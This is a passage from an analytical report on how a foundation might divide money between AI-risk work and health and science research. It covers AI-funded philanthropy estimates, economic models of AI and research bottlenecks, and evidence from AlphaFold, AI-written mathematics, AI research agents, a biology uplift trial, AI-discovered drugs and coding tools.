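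Funders could fill some of these gaps by promising to pay for results. In 2009, five governments, the Gates Foundation and others committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Renaissance Philanthropy credits the commitment with speeding up distribution by five years and saving an estimated 700,000 lives by 2020. CGD recommends such commitments when a funder knows what it needs but not who can best supply it. An AI tool for checking published studies could qualify, because a funder can specify in advance what the tool must do. Basic neuroscience needs ordinary grants because funders can't specify its discoveries in advance.

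### When people are scarcer than money

A small field may lack people who could use more money well. If 60 cents of every extra dollar for the small area in the worked example only raised the pay of people who would have worked there anyway, the area's advantage would fall from 3.3 to 1.3. Training more people would help, but probably too late if transformative AI arrives early.

Nan Ransohoff, who runs public-goods work at the payments company Stripe, thinks shortages like this will soon be common. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) calculates that 50 billion dollars a year could pay for six Gates Foundations, 100 GiveWells or 5,000 Institutes for Progress. She says that American charities could absorb that much without great trouble, but that new donors may not find enough organisations they want to support. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately*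 makes a similar case for starting projects before the money arrives.

Health delivery has more room to grow. CGD names large charities that already spend $1 billion or more a year, and estimates that Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, could use $4 to $5 billion just to expand malaria vaccination by 2030. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, spent about $100 million on its international programmes in 2024 and says it could deliver $1.4 billion within a few years. The International Rescue Committee can treat 600,000 severely malnourished children a year and thinks it could raise that to 10 million within five years, at a yearly cost of $450 million. It expects the cost per child to fall from $67 to $44, so returns would increase as the programme grows.

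These are partly the organisations' own estimates, and the CGD staff who collected them have worked closely with several of the charities. Children in remote places will also cost more to reach. Even so, health delivery can probably absorb a sudden increase in funding better than AI-risk work can, because it mostly involves repeating what already works. Choosing between programmes may be the harder part. Ransohoff thinks trusted advisers such as GiveWell and Coefficient would have to grow five- or tenfold to handle the new money.

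### Will money still be scarce in a few years?

CGD's articles say the AI boom could produce $37 to $100 billion of philanthropy a year over the next few years, a range Ransohoff calculated by adding up three sources of money at May 2026 valuations. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), the introduction to CGD's series, starts the range at $50 billion.

| Source of money | Calculation | Charitable assets |
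|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | $220 billion |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a company worth $900 billion | $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | An estimate of staff donations, scaled up cautiously | $60 billion |
| Total | | $370 billion |

Spending a tenth of this $370 billion each year would come to $37 billion. If both companies doubled in value and donors spent 15% a year, the annual total would be $111 billion, which she rounds down to about $100 billion.

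Anthropic's valuation has since grown more than its founders' pledge. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports a valuation of 1.5 trillion dollars at the November listing, two-thirds higher than Ransohoff's figure, and puts the pledge at 112 billion, only a quarter higher. This implies that the founders own about 9% of the company rather than 13%. The shares fell below their offer price within a week of the listing.

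The spending rate is more doubtful. The OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion in shares and share rights at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and gave away about $41 million that year, or one dollar in 4,000. Its giving is now speeding up. In March it promised to give $1 billion over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). By December it had approved that much in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). A billion dollars is still only 0.6% of its assets.

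In the Asterisk discussion, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich says that even wealthy people gave only about 1 to 1.5% a year during earlier booms. At 1.5%, Ransohoff's 370 billion would yield less than 6 billion dollars a year. Private foundations must pay out at least 5%, which would yield 18.5 billion. Many employees will instead use donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor a tax deduction immediately and let them choose charities later. Allardice and Goldberg (2026), in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, say that these funds hold over 300 billion dollars and have no minimum payout. About a quarter of the money leaves each year, but a substantial part of that goes to other donor-advised funds. (Allardice runs GiveDirectly and Goldberg founded Founders Pledge, which advises donors, so both would gain from faster giving.)

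Many of Anthropic's employees also cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL. But Reich expects people who believe transformative AI will come early to give faster, because they think money will matter less afterwards. For the next few years, $5 billion to $40 billion a year seems a better planning range than $37 billion to $100 billion.

Even in the lower half of that range, new giving could double the size of the AI-risk field. If donors gave 20 billion dollars a year and 5% of it went to AI-risk work, the field would gain a billion dollars a year. Health funding would change less, even on CGD's optimistic assumption that a third of the new giving goes to global development. At Ransohoff's lower figure, that third would be just over 12 billion dollars, about half of the fall in American aid.

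This gives the board a reason to spend its AI-risk money early. Suppose the area receives 1 billion dollars in 2027 and has a 50% chance of receiving 4 billion in 2030, and otherwise stays at 1 billion. The expected value of 1/*G* in 2030 is 0.625 of its 2027 level, so a dollar spent in 2027 does 1.6 times as much good as one spent in 2030. Investing the dollar at 5% a year until 2030 would reduce this advantage to about 1.4 times. Using the average forecast of 2.5 billion would wrongly give an advantage of 2.5 times before interest, because it understates how valuable the dollar would be if the new money never came. Early spending on people who can find and assess projects would also help later donors use their money well.

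The new money also depends on the companies that AI-risk researchers scrutinise. TNW argues that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for independent scrutiny just as the need for it grew. Whether the need grew would depend on why the shares fell. If AI progress had stalled, the need would probably shrink too, but after a serious accident it could grow while donors became poorer. A foundation with little wealth in AI shares would then be especially useful, so it has some reason to keep part of its AI-risk budget in reserve.

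## When does AI progress raise the value of other research, and when does it lower it?

The value of the next dollar in a research area depends on how much money the area already has and on what AI can do there. If AI gets much better at designing antibiotics, a laboratory that tests them will have better candidates, so it may deserve more money. It may deserve less if AI can also predict the test results, or if there are soon more good antibiotics than doctors need. Economists analyse such cases with a *production function*, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs produces.

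### An example with two inputs

Call the research work that AI performs *K*, and everything else that research needs, such as experiments, clinical trials, people and instruments, *L*. If the two have equal weight, research output *Y* is

*Y* = (½*K*^*a* + ½*L*^*a*)^(1/*a*), with *a* = 1 − 1/ε

where ε is the *elasticity of substitution*, a number for how easily one input can replace the other. At an elasticity of 0.5 the formula simplifies to 2/(1/*K* + 1/*L*), which can never be more than twice the smaller input. At an elasticity of 2 it becomes (½√*K* + ½√*L*)², and a lot of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

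Suppose *K* and *L* both start at 1, so *Y* is also 1. AI then improves until *K* is 10, while nobody adds experiments or trials.

| | Before | After, elasticity 0.5 | After, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research output | 1 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| Ceiling on output as *K* keeps growing | – | 2 | None |
| Extra output per unit of extra *L* | 0.50 | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| Extra value per unit of extra *L*, if value is log *Y* | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.24 |

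The third row shows the marginal product of *L*, which rises in both cases because each experiment now has more AI work to go with it. But the board cares about what discoveries are worth, and the tenth new antibiotic is worth less than the first. If value rises with the logarithm of output, the value added by one more unit of *L* is its marginal product divided by output, shown in the last row. AI progress raises this value at an elasticity of 0.5, which makes AI a complement to experiments and trials, and halves it at an elasticity of 2, which makes AI a substitute.

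Whether AI progress raises the value of the other inputs depends both on how well AI can replace them and on how fast further discoveries lose value. Suppose that each 1% increase in output makes the next discovery worth η% less. The value of a little more *L* is then proportional to *Y*^(1/ε − η), so AI progress raises it when 1/ε is greater than η and lowers it when 1/ε is less than η. The dividing line is an elasticity of 1 for a logarithm (η = 1) and 0.5 if η is 2. If discoveries never lose value (η = 0), AI progress makes the other inputs more valuable at any elasticity.

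For science as a whole, η may be close to zero. On Clancy's scale, where wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, raising everyone's income by 1% adds the same wellbeing however rich people already are. So if *Y* counts percentage points of income growth, further discoveries don't lose value. But for a single disease, η could be large. For example, a highly effective malaria vaccine would leave few deaths for a second one to prevent.

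### When the funder can move money

The example keeps *L* fixed, but a funder who saves money on AI work can spend it on experiments. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory or public institute that divides a fixed budget between machines and people so as to make the fastest progress. (He is the Jones of Jones and Summers.)

The same reasoning applies to the two-input example if the price of AI work falls by 90%. At an elasticity of 0.5, AI's best share of the budget falls from 50% to 24%, and output rises 2.3-fold. At an elasticity of 2, AI's best share rises from 50% to 91%, and output rises 5.5-fold. Cheaper AI is therefore a reason to spend a larger share on everything else when the elasticity is 0.5, and a smaller share when it is 2.

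How much to spend on research in total is a separate question. In Benjamin Jones's model, progress is proportional to the budget, so better AI multiplies what every research dollar achieves. If the value of progress is logarithmic, this doesn't change the value of the next dollar, because log(productivity × budget) equals log(productivity) + log(budget), and AI changes only the first term. A funder who values progress this way should reallocate money within research as AI improves, but has no reason to move money between research and bednets. If the value of additional discoveries falls more slowly than a logarithm implies, better AI is a reason to spend more on research in total.

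A foundation controls only a small part of any field's budget. If technology companies pay for ten times as much AI work, at a tenth of the old price, while trial budgets stay the same, then *K* is 10 and *L* is 1, as in the table. A dollar for trials then does ten times as much good as a dollar for AI work if the elasticity is 0.5, but only about a third as much if it is 2.

A grant labeled "AI-enabled science" can add mainly to *K* or mainly to *L*. Paying for researchers to use an AI model adds to *K*. The robotic laboratory that screens antibiotics adds mostly to *L*, because it makes experiments cheaper, and experiments are the scarce input when the elasticity is low.

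### How easily can AI replace the rest of research?

Benjamin Jones uses an elasticity of 0.5 in most of his examples. He takes it from his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which found an elasticity below 1 in every field and a median of about 0.5. That study compared teams of people, not people with machines, so it is indirect evidence about AI. As further evidence, he notes that his computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by anything like that factor.

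In his model, AI can improve by getting better at the tasks it already does or by taking over more tasks from people. The table gives the limits as machines become infinitely good at the tasks they do. It assumes that the elasticity is 0.5 and that machines, materials and buildings initially make up a third of research costs.

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | Progress per research dollar |
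|---|---|
| Half of the work people don't do now | 1.44 times as fast |
| All of the work people don't do now | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus a quarter of people's tasks | 4 times |
| The same, plus half of people's tasks | 9 times |
| The same, plus nine-tenths of people's tasks | 225 times |

How much AI speeds up progress depends far more on how many research tasks it can do than on how well it does them. Benjamin Jones defines transformative AI as a tenfold speed-up, which requires AI to take over more than half of people's research tasks, however capable it is. Ord's threshold was only a doubling. If machines start with half of all research tasks, the same formula implies that progress would be 2.5 times as fast if AI took over a quarter of people's tasks and all research machines became ten times as productive as they are now. A doubling is therefore quite possible even if bottlenecks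 make a tenfold speed-up doubtful.

The elasticity and the share of tasks also vary by field. Nearly all the work in pure mathematics is thinking, so a very capable AI could speed it up enormously, while drug development also requires work with cells, animals and patients. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, find differences within fields too. For example, AlphaFold is a strong aid to design, while tools that help scientists choose questions have a subtler effect. A funder should therefore ask which step is slow in each project, not just whether the field uses AI.

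Health research can also run into a second bottleneck. People cured of cancer would still die of heart disease, stroke or dementia, so large gains in lifespan depend on progress against the diseases where research is slowest. This favours spreading health research across diseases, including those where AI has so far helped little.

### Weak links in the whole economy

A single laboratory's bottlenecks may not matter much if the rest of the economy grows quickly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones examine how automation affects growth across the economy when tasks are hard to substitute for one another. They start from the economist William Baumol's observation that sectors that improve quickly, such as farming, shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly expand. Growth then depends on what is essential and hard to improve.

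Aghion and colleagues apply this to research. If machines take over some research tasks and then no more, ideas come faster for a time, but in most versions of the model long-run growth returns to its old rate because researchers are still scarce. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth is permanently faster because the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If machines take over every task, and past discoveries make new ones easier, income in the model becomes infinite in a finite time.

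No real economy can have infinite income, and Aghion and colleagues suggest several obstacles that might arise first. Good ideas may be running out, in which case AI would be better at searching for them but there would be fewer left to find. Physical laws also limit some essential activities, such as generating electricity. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power stations have improved only modestly, and thermodynamics leaves little room for further improvement.

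Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on these "weak links". (This is Charles Jones, who also co-wrote the previous paper.) If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy, total output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(ε / (1 − ε)).

Software is about 2% of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Cognitive work that people could do remotely is perhaps a third of GDP. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise GDP by 50% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 18% at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

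Those results depend heavily on the elasticity between tasks. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States, which is not quite the same measure. With those values in the formula, perfecting a third of the economy raises output by 39% at the bottom of the range and fifteenfold at the top. Erdil and Besiroglu distinguish a lasting rise in the growth rate from a one-off rise in output, and argue that the latter could be very large despite bottlenecks. Even Jones and Tonetti's formula allows for this. If people had to do 5% of tasks for ever and machines did the rest perfectly, output would eventually be 3.6 times as high at an elasticity of 0.3 and 20 times as high at 0.5.

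Weak links may also make AI more dangerous. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that breaking one link can break a chain. An AI that was superhuman only at programming would not cure many diseases by itself, but someone could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The risks could therefore arrive well before most of the benefits, which strengthens the case for AI-risk work even for a board that expects clinical trials to slow medical progress for decades.

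### Could AI remove the weak links?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts to how seriously each side takes weak links. The optimists' best reply is that AI will also make the scarce inputs less scarce. It could design better robots, which could build and run laboratories, and the extra wealth could pay for more research. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of this kind, in which machines can build more machines.

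*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. In the first, progress in one research sector helps others. For example, better software helps hardware research, and better hardware helps software research. In the second, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simulation, AI fully automates software research but only 5% of tasks in other sectors, and growth explodes within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks do not change the result as long as automation spreads fast enough.

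Jones and Tonetti reach a similar condition. In their main case, the combined feedback is roughly (0.5 + 1.43*x*)/3, where *x* is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. Growth can explode if this exceeds 1, which requires *x* to be above about 1.75. They use an *x* of 1.7 for American business as a whole and 4 for the computer industry. At 1.7, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaved like the computer industry, incomes would become infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always needed people.

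The gap between 1.7 and 1.75 is much too small to rely on, because Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had performed in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". An economy just past the threshold would take a very long time to explode, so the imprecision matters less. The practical disagreement is over whether AI will automate tasks several times faster than earlier machines did, which can't be settled with historical data.

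The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the sceptics' reply that automating most tasks has very different effects from automating all of them, and that services such as healthcare and education have long been hard to make more efficient. Some growth models also leave out obstacles that matter in medicine. *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, includes some bottlenecks but not regulations that stop AI from doing certain jobs. It also uses a fixed number for how well AI and human labour combine, although that could change as AI improves.

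The sceptics seem to have the better case for the next several years of medicine, because a five-year trial takes five years even if AI designs it perfectly. Their case weakens over longer periods, when simulation or new kinds of evidence might reduce the need for such trials. For the board, the main difference is how long experiments and trial sites remain scarce. They could stay valuable for decades if weak links limit progress, while fast automation of physical work would make them very valuable for a few years and then cheap.

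### Will later AI make today's results redundant?

*K* and *L* are inputs that researchers use at the same time. A funder also has to think about results, because an AI system in 2035 might discover what a study funded in 2027 was meant to find. People who say that AI will replace research often conflate two questions: whether AI lowers the value of additional experiments, trials and researchers today (*same-time substitution*), and whether future AI would produce today's results anyway (*over-time substitution*).

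Suppose the malaria study has a 20% chance of leading, in 2035, to a treatment that saves 20,000 lives a year. If nobody else would find the treatment before 2055, success saves 400,000 lives, and the study saves 80,000 on average. Now suppose AI tools double the study's chance of success, but AI would also find the treatment without the study by 2038. Success then brings the treatment forward by only three years and saves 60,000 lives. The study now saves 24,000 lives on average, 70% fewer than before, even though it is twice as likely to succeed.

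Different projects combine the two effects in different ways.

| Work paid for in 2027 | Its value alongside AI | Its value once AI is much better |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling microscope images by hand | Lower, since software can do much of it | Almost none |
| Proving a mathematical conjecture | Lower, if AI can do most of the proof | Little, unless other work needs the proof early |
| Testing new drug candidates in patients | Higher, if AI proposes more good candidates than anyone can test | Lasting, unless AI greatly reduces the need for trials |
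| Collecting blood samples from malaria patients every year | Higher, since AI can learn more from each sample | Lasting, because nobody can go back and collect samples from 2027 |

The two effects often change the value of research in the same direction. If trials limit progress in 2027 and still limit it in 2035, AI makes each trial more valuable, and the results keep their value because later AI can't easily replace them. The effects conflict when a bottleneck is strong at first and then disappears, so a trial site might be very valuable in 2029 and its findings obsolete by 2034.

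Later AI can also make earlier results more valuable. AlphaFold reduced the need to determine many new protein structures by experiment, but it made the older structures it was trained on more useful than the people who measured them could have expected. This favours grants that produce good public data, even in fields where AI may soon do most of the analysis.

Companies have more reason than foundations to worry that newer work will replace their research. Aghion and colleagues model innovations that need a machine step followed by a human one, with each innovation displacing the last. As AI speeds up the machine step, each product has less time to earn money before it is replaced, and in the extreme case the private return on human research falls to zero. The public loses much less, because patients benefit from the replacement too. Companies might therefore stop paying for the human step,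 such as running a trial, while it is still the bottleneck, and a foundation's money would then do more good there.

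## What has AI done to research so far?

In the last section's models, AI is a complement or a substitute depending on an elasticity that economists have mostly taken from studies of people working with other people. Studies of AI itself are now appearing, but they cover some stages of research much better than others. Mathematicians can start checking proofs the day a company posts them, while medical researchers have to wait years for the results of each trial.

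### Fifty years of protein structures

Scientists opened the Protein Data Bank in 1971 with seven protein structures. Determining another usually took months or years of laboratory work, and the archive's managers put the average cost at roughly $100,000. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 structures, which would cost about $17 billion to replace. The final training run took less than two weeks on 128 processor cores. Even including salaries and failed attempts, DeepMind spent a small fraction of what the public had already spent on the structures.

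It took decades for that spending on broad science to produce the main input to AI-enabled science. AlphaFold 2 won CASP, a protein-prediction competition, in November 2020, 49 years after the archive opened. By July 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for over 200 million proteins.

Proteins suited AI unusually well, so a board shouldn't expect every archive to lead to another AlphaFold. The problem was clear (predict a shape from a sequence), depositors used a common format, and since 1994 CASP had tested predictions against unpublished structures. An AI system will learn much less from the malaria study's blood samples if every clinic records them differently. Ten million dollars would buy only 100 protein structures at 100,000 dollars each, but it would more than cover a year of running the American part of the archive. A foundation can therefore do more by paying for common standards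 and curation than by trying to buy a whole field's data.

AlphaFold does not seem to have put experimenters out of work. The Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Those researchers may have been more productive anyway, but the figure is consistent with predicted structures speeding up experiments.

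### Proofs by the hundred

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure and each used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

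People are checking OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics manuscripts much more slowly than the AI produced them. The quickest check uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the release because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.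 He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

If 58% of the 372 main results have no Lean proof, experts have about 216 to check by hand. At a month each, which is optimistic for a hard proof, checking these results from 46 days of computing would take 18 years of expert time.

Some of the manuscripts are also hard to read, which limits their help to other researchers even when the theorems are true. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, though another mathematician told reporters that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not follow the paper that solved one of his favourite problems.

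Lean does not remove the need for experts either. In September, OpenAI announced that the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The model took 88 hours to solve it and 17 more to write and check the solution in Lean, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, called the problem "apparently" solved and said the proof still needed checking. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues then found that the Lean code and the written paper contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports.

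A valid proof can also prove less than its publicity suggests, so even after a computer has confirmed each step, somebody still has to compare the theorem with the original problem. In late October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another prize problem. The physicist Peter Woit, a fierce critic of the release, replied in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem statement excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory.

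Older human work matters here, as it did for AlphaFold. Scientific American traced the key step in an earlier result by OpenAI's Astra model to ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019. Some of the cost figures also come only from OpenAI. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the company says nearly every October paper came from one prompt to one agent, and Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat this as unverified until they can run the model themselves.

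With those reservations, AI now seems able to do much of the work of searching for proofs of well-posed problems. This makes checking and explaining proofs more valuable, at least until Lean covers nearly all proofs. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on understanding AI results, so a donor to mathematics should ask what its own money would add.

### Research without an answer key

Most fields have no equivalent of Lean. In machine learning, a researcher has to decide which question to ask, what evidence would settle it and when to give up on an approach, and no program can certify those decisions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could make them. The study took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new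 data differs from a model's training data, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, full internet access, paid-for computing and $3,000 of model use. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The engineering went well, though, and the agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed servers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this in advance had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, so even people who study AI for a living underestimated the agents' engineering. The collaborators were closer on the overall outcome, giving a median 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better.

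The agents lacked judgment about research. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues note that developers could use a reliable AI reviewer to train better AI researchers. But because both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

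Two papers is a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. They had also already answered the same questions in their own way. The scores were low enough that bias probably doesn't explain them, and a repeat of one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. It is less clear how much the failure matters for AI timelines. Much of AI development may consist of improving measurable scores, which agents already do well. METR estimates that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress, and that could happen with agents doing the engineering while people choose the questions.

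### Novices in a laboratory

Clancy worried about faster science partly because AI could make scarce laboratory skills easier to acquire. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone could search the web, and a random half could also use the leading AI models of the time, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. The core sequence of tasks was to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

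| | With AI | Web only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row is very weak evidence because so few people finished the sequence. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.24 to 2.62. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

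In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and more of its members than of the other group completed each of 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Using a statistical model chosen after the trial to combine the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably gives a modest benefit, but it may give none. The AI models were good at step-by-step instructions and bad at choosing DNA sequences and reagents. Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

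This result is mildly reassuring about weapons and mildly disappointing for anyone hoping AI will speed up laboratory work. The trial is weak evidence about either in 2027, because its models are well over a year old and its participants were beginners. An experienced virologist might benefit more from a model because they would notice its mistakes, or less because they would need fewer instructions. A repeat of the trial with current models and some trained biologists would be a natural project for the foundation's weapons-testing team to fund.

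### Ten years of clinical trials

A drug that works in the laboratory still has to work in people. Phase I trials mainly test safety in a small group, Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials test it in many more patients. BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, published average trial success rates and durations for 2011 to 2020. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) tallies the trial results of drugs from AI-focused companies through the end of 2023.

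| Stage | Usual success rate (BIO) | Average duration (BIO) | AI-discovered drugs (Jayatunga and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52% | 2.3 years | 21 of 24 |
| Phase II | 29% | 3.6 years | 4 of 10 |
| Phase III | 58% | 3.3 years | Too few to count |
| Regulatory review | 91% | 1.3 years | Too few to count |
| All stages | 7.9% | 10.5 years | – |

AI-discovered drugs have done unusually well in Phase I trials. This suggests that AI helps chemists design molecules that the body tolerates, though companies may also have started with safer, better-understood targets. Most drugs fail in Phase II, usually because the biological theory behind them was wrong. Four of ten AI-discovered drugs succeeded in Phase II. With so few drugs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so we can't yet tell whether AI improves on the usual 29%.

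If only the Phase I improvement is real, the chance that a drug entering trials reaches patients rises from 7.9% to about 13%. If the 40% Phase II rate is also real, the chance rises to about 18%. Either would be a large gain, since the same number of drugs entering trials would produce roughly twice as many medicines.

Individual results since then have been mixed. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease. In a 12-week Phase II trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 people, so the result justifies little more than a larger trial. In May 2025, Recursion, another AI-focused company, stopped developing a drug for a brain blood-vessel disorder after longer follow-up failed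 to confirm early signs of benefit. In December 2025, Takeda reported success in two Phase III trials of the psoriasis drug zasocitinib. The drug's designers relied heavily on physical simulation as well as machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition.

Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to a drug candidate ready for final laboratory tests. If AI shortened all the work before human trials from five years to 18 months, the whole process would fall from 15.5 years to 12, a saving of less than a quarter. Further improvements in design could save at most another 18 months. A drug that enters Phase I at the start of 2027 and takes the average time will reach patients in mid-2037. The weights from the first section give a 48% chance that transformative AI arrives before then.

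Biology explains only part of the ten and a half years. If a disease takes two years to worsen, researchers need about two years to see whether a drug slows it. But they also spend time finding patients, signing contracts with hospitals, raising money for the next phase and waiting for approval. Scientists created RTS,S in 1987, and in 2021 it became the first malaria vaccine that the World Health Organization recommended for wide use. The Phase III trial took only about five of those 34 years.

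Better organisation can remove much of that delay without any AI. In March 2020, British researchers began recruiting Covid-19 patients for the RECOVERY trial in ordinary hospitals, using short forms and a simple outcome, death within 28 days. By mid-June they had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Most diseases have fewer patients at once and slower outcomes, but trial networks with staff, contracts and ethical approvals already in place could still help with many of them. Coefficient Giving has its own plans for trial infrastructure.

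### What scientists choose to study

AI may also change which questions scientists work on. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Qianyue Hao and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier. But their fields as a whole covered a narrower range of topics, by about 5% in the version that *Nature* later published.

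The career gaps are much too large to be the effect of AI alone. Ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories probably adopt new tools first, and would have published more anyway. The narrowing is smaller but easier to explain, because AI works best where data is already plentiful. If thousands of scientists each sensibly choose to go where the data is, fewer are left to study subjects without any.

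*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more encouraging. It links AI use to papers that are more novel and more often cited, especially when researchers adapt AI to their field instead of just importing a tool. The two findings are compatible, since a paper can combine ideas in a new way on a crowded topic. Both rely on publication records, which are an indirect measure of whether anyone learned something important.

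A funder can respond to the narrowing more easily than an individual scientist. If AI draws researchers towards data-rich subjects, some good questions elsewhere will become more neglected, so a grant to study them is less likely to pay for work that someone would have done anyway. The malaria study is a plausible example, especially if the researchers share their samples and measurements.

### Writing code and shipping it

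Software offers the best measurements of what happens when AI speeds up one step of the work and people remain responsible for later ones. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table gives its estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools: those that complete lines of code, those that edit code alongside the programmer, and those that work alone on an assigned task.

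| Stage | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Finished releases | 1.3 times |

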